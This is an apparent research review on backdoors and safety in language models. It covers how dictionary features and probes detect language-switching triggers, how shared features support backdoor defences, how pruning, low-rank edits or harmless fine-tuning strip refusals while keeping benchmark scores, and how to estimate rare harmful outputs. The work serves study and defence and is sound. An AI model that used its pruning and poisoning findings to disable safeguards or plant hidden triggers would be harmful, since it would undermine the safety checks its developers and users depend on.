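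The first measure was how well a feature detects the trigger. Precision P is the share of a feature's firings that occur on triggered prompts, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The comparison prompts included ordinary translation requests, so a feature that responded to any request for French would score poorly.

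The other two measures test whether features control the language switch. For steering, Antoun and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched language. For ablation, they replaced the activations on triggered prompts with the dictionary's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten candidate features, and measured how far the rate of switching fell. They counted an ablation as valid only if the model still switched at least half the time with the intact reconstruction.

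The table gives the best results for two layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The rows with triggered data cover only the main type of dictionary that Antoun and colleagues trained:

| Layer and trigger | Triggered training data | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest valid ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
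| | none | 0.82 | 91% | not reported |
| Layer 15, German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| | 1% | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| | none | 0.91 | 93% | not reported |
| Layer 26, French | 0.02% | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| | 1% | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |
| | none | 0.17 | not reported | 36 points |
| Layer 26, German | 0.02% | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |
| | 1% | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |
| | none | not reported | not reported | 53 points |

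Each figure is the best result from a search over settings, so the figures in a row can come from different dictionaries. The median result was sometimes much worse. At layer 15, the median F1 for the French trigger was 0.32 when 0.02% of the data was triggered, compared with 1.00 when 1% was. So when triggered examples were scarce, dictionaries could still learn a good detector, but not reliably.

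A second type of dictionary was sometimes the better detector, with a best F1 of 0.96 for both triggers at layer 26 in the enriched condition. But it gave almost no control over the switching. The one exception was at layer 15 in the same condition, where removing its features cut German by 90 points.

An auditor might face a much smaller share than 0.02%. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and that the number hardly depends on the size of the model. Three hundred documents in a corpus of a billion would be 0.00003% of it. If a dictionary were trained on a random hundredth of that corpus, its training data would include about three of them. But in early tests by Antoun and colleagues, 50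 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, were not enough to make a different family of models respond reliably to the trigger.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A feature that detects a trigger perfectly may have no influence on what the model does next. In the enriched condition, one attention dictionary at layer 15 had a feature with an F1 of 1.00 for the French trigger. Steering with that dictionary's candidate features produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and ablating them on triggered prompts did not reduce switching to French. A residual-stream dictionary at the same layer had a feature with an F1 of 0.999. But with that dictionary, steering produced French 89% of the time, and ablation cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

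A likely explanation is that editing an attention layer's output changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream. If earlier layers have already written the signal there, later layers can still read it.

Suppressing the backdoor was also easier than inducing it. In the same residual-stream dictionary, ablation cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but steering never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, so steering along one direction may not be enough to start it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from a trigger-free dictionary at that layer produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The features that best detect the trigger probably differ from those that best represent German.

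Conversely, features can control the behaviour without detecting the trigger well. At layer 12 of the smallest model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, yet ablating features reduced the switching by 86 percentage points. An auditor who filtered out poor detectors would therefore have missed the features with the largest effect on the switching.

Ranking features by their estimated effect on the output did not solve this either. At the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, a standard gradient-based estimate ranked three candidate features among the 20 most influential on most prompts. When Antoun and colleagues removed all three, the rate of French output rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. They interpret these features as signs that the model has already chosen French.

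### What a blind audit would find

The trigger-free condition comes closest to a real audit, in which nobody knows the trigger and the dictionary's training data do not contain it. Dictionaries trained in this condition still partly captured the backdoor. At layer 15, they had features that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German trigger with an F1 of 0.91, and other features that could switch the model's language on clean prompts. At layer 26, removing candidate features cut the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and of triggered German from 92% to 39%. The drop in French was larger than with dictionaries trained on either kind of triggered data.

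However, Antoun and colleagues calculated these scores, and chose the features to test, using prompts that contained the known triggers. A real auditor would not have those prompts. On ordinary text, a feature that promotes German looks like a normal part of a multilingual model, and nothing about it suggests a link to a Latin phrase. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

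Rarity also makes detection harder than the F1 scores suggest. Triggered prompts made up about 4% of the test set. Suppose a detector has 82% precision on that set, meaning that 82% of its alarms are real. If triggered prompts were a thousand times rarer and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

At layer 15, reconstructing the activations was sometimes enough to suppress the backdoor. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions from the trigger-free dictionaries that had steered best, French appeared on only 16% of triggered prompts and German on none, even though no features had been removed. An auditor who studied only the reconstruction would see a model in which the backdoor hardly works. This gives some support to the idea of running only the part of a model that is understood.

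But a dictionary's reconstructions can suppress a backdoor even when the dictionary has a feature for the trigger. Two residual-stream dictionaries from the enriched condition, each with about five active features per token, contained perfect detectors for both triggers. Their reconstructions still cut the rate of French to zero and German to 11% and 33%. Dictionaries for language models often use dozens or hundreds of active features per token, so reconstructions from five are crude and may well damage ordinary abilities too.

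### A signal that language probes missed

Linear probes can also be used to look for backdoors. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to recognize one property, such as the language of a text. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to distinguish French from English. The probes identified ordinary French text at every layer. On prompts with the French trigger, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers and switched to French only near the end.

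The signal was there all along. Kulumba and colleagues traced it with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. They found three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) gather information about the trigger at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
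2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal persists at that position without any one layer adding much to it.
3. In the last layer, the feed-forward part converts the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

To test whether the middle stage was necessary, they replaced the activation at the last position in a triggered run with one from a run with a corrupted trigger. The preference for French disappeared no matter which layer they did this at. Their usual method of corruption, replacing the trigger's input vectors with random noise, often made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated the test at three layers using the vectors of common English words instead. This removed about 95% of the effect.

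The abstract describes the hidden signal as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. Kulumba and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this. They write that in the layers where the signal is best hidden, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." They estimated the normal direction by subtracting each English sentence's activation from its French translation's, and these differences pointed consistently the same way only in layers 0 to 5.

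The better-supported finding is that these probes missed a signal that the output depended on. They were trained on thirty pairs of sentences, a small set for activations with 4,096 dimensions, so better probes might have detected it. The patching experiment replaced everything at the last position, so it shows where in the text the signal travels, but not which directions carry it or whether it is faint. The probes may simply have tested for the wrong property, since a model about to switch to French need not represent the text so far as French.

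### Backdoors reuse ordinary machinery

The last stage of the mechanism is much less hidden. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that responded most to each trigger with the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Across the three model sizes, three to six of the ten heads were the same. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) between 0.18 and 0.43, while random choice would give one below 0.01.

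This weakens the case that a dictionary must miss a backdoor. The components that produce French are active on a large share of Gaperon's ordinary text, so their activity has plenty of variance and any reasonable dictionary should represent it. Only the connection from the trigger to those components is rare. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor the heads involved in a known behaviour for signs of hijacking. They also warn that removing those heads could damage the model's general abilities, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

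### Features shared by different backdoors

Some dictionary features respond to more than one trigger. In the residual-stream dictionary that gave Antoun and colleagues their best French results, the same feature detected both the French and German triggers, each with an F1 of 0.999. At a lower threshold of 0.8, the two triggers shared features in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the 10 eligible layers of the smallest model.

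In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found features shared by much more varied backdoors. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and looked for the features whose activity differed most. They used public dictionaries that had not been trained on these backdoors. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors (harmful compliance, password-locked behaviour and a fixed unwanted message). Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a different backdoor, which made the model misjudge sentiment, by 96%.

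They then trained a detector on features from a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The detector is therefore picking up something general, but the scores don't show whether it could find a one-in-a-million trigger without raising many false alarms. It transferred less well to a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the model's weights directly. There are also theoretical limits on what any detector can guarantee.

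Not all backdoors rely on the same kinds of feature. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. Let g be the logit of the attacker's chosen answer minus that of the correct one. The part of the change that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

I = [g(poisoned, triggered) − g(poisoned, clean)] − [g(clean model, triggered) − g(clean model, clean)]

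In three attacks on one model, this accounted for at least 86.6% of the total change, as one would expect of a backdoor. One of the features behind it had an average activation of 0.4 or 0.5 in the first three combinations and 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger. Such features made up 47% of the top contributors when the poisoned training examples had false labels, but only 21% when the labels were correct. In the latter case, the largest group, at 46%, consisted of features that were also active in normal processing. An auditor could see these features in ordinary data but would find it hard to tell that anything was wrong with them.

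Zeng and colleagues also tested a defence that works without knowing the trigger. It finds the features whose average activity on suspect inputs differs most from their activity on a small set of clean inputs, and resets them to their values in a reference model. Attack success rates were between 61% and 100% without the defence. The defence cut them to at most 28% with the public base model as the reference, and to at most 15% with a clean fine-tuned model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zeng and colleagues reported the settings that gave the lowest success rate without much loss of accuracy, and a defender who did not know the trigger could not measure that rate to choose the settings.

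The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Clean or reference model | Known trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting trigger features (Antoun and colleagues) | not needed | needed |
| Building the shared detector (Mahmoud and colleagues) | needed | needed for the backdoors used to build it |
| Applying that detector to a new backdoor | not needed | not needed, but the prompt must contain the trigger |
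| Classifying features by role (Zeng and colleagues) | needed | needed |
| Resetting suspicious features (Zeng and colleagues) | needed | not needed, but the suspect inputs must contain the trigger |

Defenders can meet some of these requirements. They can build the shared detector from backdoors they already understand, and the developers of many open models publish the base versions. Such a detector could help monitor a deployed model, because it would be running when someone uses the trigger. But it can't find a backdoor in advance from text that lacks the trigger.

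The defence that resets features has a similar weakness, because it chooses which features to reset by their average activity over all the suspect inputs. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 14 whenever the trigger appears. If half the suspect inputs contain the trigger, the average rises by 7 and the feature stands out. If only one in a million does, the average rises by 0.000014, and the defence would almost certainly not reset the feature.

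## Can small weight changes that leave performance intact remove safety behaviour?

Deleting a few specific directions from a chat model's weight matrices can make it stop refusing most harmful requests without lowering its scores on ordinary tests. A short round of training on harmless data can have a similar effect. Either change can have little effect on general performance but a large effect on refusals. Physicists and biologists have studied this kind of mismatch for about twenty years in what they call sloppy models.

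### Sloppy models

The Fisher information that some pruning methods use comes from a matrix F. If the model gives output y the probability p(y|x) on input x, then

F = average of s sᵀ, where s is the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to the parameters

The average covers many inputs and, for each input, outputs drawn from the model itself. A small change Δθ to the parameters alters the predictions, as measured by KL divergence, by about

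½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The eigenvectors of F are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. A step of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ produces a change of about λr²/2, so stiff directions have large eigenvalues and sloppy ones have small eigenvalues.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues calculated such eigenvalues for 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and circadian rhythms. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move over a thousand times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant directions. Some models aren't sloppy. *Extracting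 falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives the example of fitting a plane to data, where all the eigenvalues are about the same size.

Modellers drop sloppy directions because data barely constrain them and predictions can be good without them. One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Fitting its 48 parameters to 14 experiments left each parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

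The best justification for dropping a detail is a small number that controls its effect, as White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) explain in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*. Thermodynamics, for example, ignores molecular fluctuations, and the resulting error shrinks as the system grows, so physicists know which experiments would expose it. Sloppy models often have no such number. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) instead defends simple models on the ground that they reflect how much we can learn from the data. This is a good reason to drop a parameter, but only for that kind of data.

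White and colleagues simulated five experiments that other researchers had picked from more than 160,000 candidates. Together, the five should determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10%. The simulations used a more detailed model with 70 parameters, which stood in for reality. Some details that the 48-parameter model omits became relevant in the new experiments, and the model predicted less well after being fitted to them than before, even though its parameters were much more certain.

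### Sloppy for performance, stiff for safety

As an illustration, take a network with just two parameter directions and measure both its ordinary performance and its safety. The curvatures here are invented:

| Direction | Performance curvature | Safety curvature | Performance cost of a unit step | Safety cost of a unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 |

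An engineer who looked only at performance would call the second direction sloppy and feel free to change it. But a unit step along it costs 10,000 times as much in safety as in performance. Sloppiness is therefore relative to the observable, as irrelevance is in physics. (The low-gain directions of the unembedding are a related case, since they hardly move the logits but can change the prediction.)

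Adding a few safety examples to the data wouldn't help much. The Fisher matrix for a mixture of inputs is the weighted average of the matrices for its parts. If one input in 10,000 tests safety, the second direction's curvature rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, while the first direction's stays near 100. The engineer has to calculate a separate matrix for the safety inputs to see the problem.

In real networks, however, the directions that are stiff for safety may also be stiff for everything else. If so, nobody could damage safety without damaging performance. This has to be tested empirically.

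### Removing refusals by pruning

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusals and little else in two Llama 2 chat models. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss L would change if they set it to zero:

|w × ∂L/∂w|, averaged over a dataset

They ranked the weights twice, once using refusals of harmful requests and once using answers to ordinary instructions. Then they deleted weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second. In the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting under 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Guessing would score about 0.375, so a drop to 0.5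 would erase roughly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Their low-rank experiment gives cleaner evidence. In each weight matrix, they found the six output directions that mattered most for refusals and removed only the parts of those directions at right angles to the 96 that mattered most for ordinary instructions. Attack success rose to 71% in normal use and to 91% and 97% under two kinds of deliberate attack, while accuracy was still 0.58.

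When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important direction for refusals without first subtracting the directions important for ordinary language, accuracy fell to 0.38, about the level of guessing. So the directions that matter most for refusing are also vital for ordinary language, and an analyst has to set those aside to find the ones that matter mainly for refusing.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the stronger idea that safety occupies its own subspace, which a defender could protect. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the directions of greatest change. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

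These directions made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than random directions that held an equal share of the change. In another test, a fifth of the training data was harmful. Removing the change along the same directions reduced harmfulness no faster than random removal did, and it reduced mathematical ability faster. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions reflect learning in general.

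This is compatible with the pruning results for two reasons. First, Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how far alignment had moved the weights, without first excluding those that ordinary ability depends on. Second, an attacker needs only one set of directions whose removal stops refusals, while a defender has to block every change that could stop them. When Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions, attack success still reached 89%, compared with 94% with nothing frozen.

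### Does curvature bend training towards unsafe directions?

It is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights along the sensitive directions at all. Suppose 100 directions out of a billion control refusals. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, about a ten-millionth of the squared length of the change would lie along those 100.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training starts out in a safe direction and then bends. If the weights follow the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss for a time t, they move by about

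−t g + (t²/2) H g

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The first term may have no component along the sensitive directions, but the second can still have one.

The two-direction network shows how this works. Let x and y be the distances moved along the first and second directions, and let the fine-tuning loss be x + xy. At the start, the gradient points only along x. But as x becomes negative, increasing y starts to lower the loss, and y grows roughly as t²/2, where t is training time. The safety cost of moving along y is 50y², or about 12.5t⁴, so doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the cost sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

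Springer and colleagues set out three conditions for this to happen in a real network: the curvature of safety is concentrated in a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to them, and Hg has a substantial component along them. From these conditions they derive that the loss of safety grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, and they call the loss "structurally inevitable" when the conditions hold.

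The derivation assumes that the aligned model matches the ideal behaviour exactly. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that the safety loss is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved. The proof has a gap under either assumption, because the distance moved grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A lower bound such as 12.5t⁴ − Ct³ is negative early in training, so it guarantees nothing there. The two-direction example avoids this problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The bending could happen, but proving the general t⁴ law requires a tighter bound on the error.

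Springer and colleagues' experiments test other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, and another model rated the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all of Llama's weights on three ordinary datasets raised its score from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. The score reached 3.65 to 3.82 after the same training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their effect on safety, and 4.51 after training on openly harmful data.

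They then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model, essentially ΔθᵀFΔθ with F estimated from safe replies. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the ordinary ones, but it didn't clearly distinguish the selected instructions. It also didn't track harmfulness under LoRA, a common method that trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights.

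A high overlap score means that the weights ended up far along sensitive directions. The score is the same whether their path curved into those directions or headed there from the start. Telling the two apart requires measuring Hg, which Springer and colleagues thought would take too much computation. They found that the eigenvalues of F fall off steeply, as the first condition requires. But they estimated F from 100 replies, which allows at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any network, so only the steep fall within those 100 counts as evidence.

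### Flattening and re-sharpening

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, began with larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave them extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The resulting models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary instructions. The table shows what happened to Llama, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, as the measure of performance:

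| Safety examples | Fine-tuning method | Attack success afterwards | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | all weights | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| 256 | LoRA | 24.5% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| About 10,000 | all weights | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| About 10,000 | LoRA | 11.0% | 63.1% | 65.3% |

Training all of Llama's weights left its performance far from intact, since guessing scores 25% on MMLU. The LoRA results are better evidence of a selective effect, because the models became less safe while their MMLU scores rose slightly. The most striking case is Qwen, whose attack success rate rose from zero to 72.4% after full fine-tuning with 256 safety examples, while its MMLU score fell by only three points.

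To explain this, Guo and colleagues estimated Fisher matrices for separate blocks of weights, from 100 refusals and from 100 answers to science questions. They estimated each matrix's rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, by counting the eigenvalues above a small threshold. Both ranks were low and differed only modestly, at 8 for safety and 11 for science. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the 64 largest for safety, compared with 27% for science. Part of this may come from the data, since refusals are much more alike than answers to science questions and their gradients probably point in more similar directions.

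Guo and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue through training. Safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions reduced it further in the middle layers, but in the last layer's down projection it rose 11.2-fold for safety and only 1.2-fold for science. On their account, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

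The damage is easy to repair, which supports this account. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero. In the version of Llama with the most safety training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

In another of their experiments, copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This gives little evidence about where in the network the damage occurred, because only a normalization step and the unembedding come after that activation, so copying it transfers nearly everything that determines the first word.

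### Is an aligned model sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of safety to sharp curvature in the aligned model. Guo and colleagues find that the aligned model is comparatively flat and that the sharpness appears in the last layers after fine-tuning. The difference matters for defence because, if curvature fell a hundredfold, the same small weight change would do a hundredth of the damage, and flattening would be a sensible aim for safety training.

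Some of the disagreement is about what "sharp" means. Springer and colleagues measured how steeply the eigenvalues fall off within one aligned model, while Guo and colleagues compared their absolute size before and after safety training. Dividing every eigenvalue by 100 would flatten a model without changing its rank, so both findings could be true of the same network.

The absolute sizes are also hard to interpret, because both groups estimated F from replies in a dataset. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that this "empirical Fisher" can be a poor substitute for the true Fisher, which uses outputs drawn from the model. As the model fits the dataset's replies more closely, the gradients on them shrink towards zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, even where the true curvature remains.

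For example, a model with a single parameter θ might refuse with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its true Fisher information is p(1 − p), but the empirical version, calculated from refusals only, is (1 − p)². If safety training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the empirical value falls a hundredfold, while the true value falls only about fivefold. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.83, the empirical value rises more than elevenfold and the true value rises about threefold.

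These changes are close to those that Guo and colleagues report, and their 100 refusals came from the data they had used for safety training. Much of the flattening may therefore show only that the model had learned those refusals well. But this can't easily explain why the middle layers flattened in the experiment while the last ones sharpened, since a worse fit to the refusals should enlarge the gradients in every layer by a similar factor.

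Curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In these models, doubling a layer's down projection and halving its up projection leaves every output unchanged but divides the curvature of the down projection by four. Absolute values from different models, such as those in the two papers, therefore can't be compared. Within one model, fine-tuning on 100 examples is unlikely to rescale the weights enough to produce an 11.2-fold rise.

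A better comparison would use the true Fisher matrix for the same network before safety training, after safety training and after fine-tuning. Kunstner and colleagues point out that replacing each reply in the dataset with one drawn from the model gives an unbiased estimate of this matrix for the same amount of computation.

### What refusal tests leave out

In all these experiments, safety means refusing an openly harmful request. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked certain refusal phrases, so nonsense would count as a success. Nonsense replies are unlikely to explain the 71% in their low-rank experiment, because accuracy was unchanged, but they could inflate the figures for badly damaged models. The other groups used language models to judge the replies, which should reduce this problem.

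A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. This matters especially for the repaired models, because a model might learn from ten example refusals to turn down harmless requests too. The usual multiple-choice tests would probably not reveal this, since they compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't require the model to write a reply. The safety tests are also small. Wei and colleagues used 100 requests, and zero failures in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

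Refusal is also unusually easy to measure, because a well-aligned model refuses nearly every harmful request. Averaging over 100 such requests is therefore enough to find the directions that are stiff for refusal. The same average would not reveal the weights behind a backdoor, which can look sloppy in both Fisher matrices if neither dataset contains the trigger.

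## Can the probability of a rare harmful output be estimated before it occurs?

Refusal tests count failures, so they work only when failures are common enough to count. Several groups are now working on low-probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in a test. In small models, the best methods work for probabilities as low as one in a billion, but the tester has to specify in advance which output to look for.

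Wu and Hilton state the problem formally. Take a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a test C that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

In their experiments, the "harmful" output is simply a chosen token t, and the event is that t gets the highest logit.

The obvious method is to run the model on n random inputs and count how often the output occurs. If the true probability is p, the expected count is np, and the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, which means 100 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion output. Wu and Hilton allowed each method only 65,536 runs and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In that many runs, sampling has a 0.007% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion token.

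The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random strings, such as hexadecimal digits, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability should still appear only about four times, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%, as Parulekar and Liu calculate.

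### Searching for inputs that trigger the output

Importance sampling makes the target output common in the test, then corrects for this with the likelihood ratio. In the coding assistant example, the hidden phrase appears in one request in a million. If a tester puts the phrase into each of 1,000 test requests with probability ½, about 500 of them will produce a security hole. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the tester gives each failure a weight of 1/500,000. The estimate is 500/(500,000 × 1,000), or one in a million, with a typical error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion requests for the same accuracy.

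The tester in this example already knows the phrase. Without that knowledge, the method has to search for inputs that produce the target, and Wu and Hilton tested two ways of searching. One uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common. A token with original probability p and average effect s gets a new probability proportional to

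p × exp(s/T)

where T controls the strength of the shift. This treats each position in the input separately, so it can miss combinations, such as an output that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs. It changes one token at a time and favours inputs that give the target a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

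If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero. For some outputs, no search is feasible. The cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string. But treating the function's outputs as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for that string's probability. Wu and Hilton use this example to show that estimating an output's probability can be far easier than finding an input that produces the output.

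### Recombining activations

Their Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) needs no triggering input. It uses the activation just before the unembedding:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest change, relative to the activations' ordinary variation, would make the target the top token.
3. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, so that a and b are uncorrelated.
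4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the fraction of combinations that would make the target the top token.

With 10,000 samples, there are 100 million combinations. Sorting avoids the need to check each one, so the calculation takes little longer than going through the original samples.

The method assumes that a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one sample in 1,000. Among 10,000 samples, about ten have a large a and about ten have a large b. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both parts large, so the estimate is one in a million. If the two parts are never large on the same input, the true probability is zero, but 10,000 samples are far too few to detect this.

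QLD also uses only values that occurred in the sample. If the assistant's hidden phrase never appeared there, no recombination can include the phrase's effect on the activation, so the estimate will leave out the backdoor.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The gradient method did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

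### Climbing through thresholds

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. Parulekar and Liu give each activation a score, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with L_K = 0,

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

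The method starts with a population of activations and picks a score threshold that some of them exceed. It replaces the rest with copies of those that exceed it, then moves the copies around at random while keeping their scores above the threshold. Then it repeats the process with a higher threshold. If about 100 of 1,000 activations survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

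The random moves require a model of which activations are typical. Parulekar and Liu fit one to activations from ordinary inputs, using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. The result is therefore a probability under the fitted distribution, and it may count activations that no text could produce.

### Are underestimates worse than overestimates?

The ranking of these methods depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

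p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It is infinite when q is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A real auditor wouldn't know those.

Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates with a family of losses that stay finite at zero. A parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5 the penalties are equal, and at α = 2 the loss is essentially Itakura–Saito. Leaving out the small correction that keeps it finite, their formulas give these penalties:

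| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for those tokens.

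Overestimates are usually safer than underestimates in a safety audit, but QLD's appear to be a side effect of its independence assumption. In a model where large values of a and b tend to occur together, the same assumption would produce underestimates. Multiplying a less biased estimate by a chosen safety factor would be easier to justify.

Both comparisons used inputs of independent random tokens and outputs of a single token. A developer could block a single token with a filter, but harmful behaviour in a deployed model usually takes many tokens.

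### Estimates for full language models

Most of the 2026 work on longer outputs fixes the prompt and examines how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

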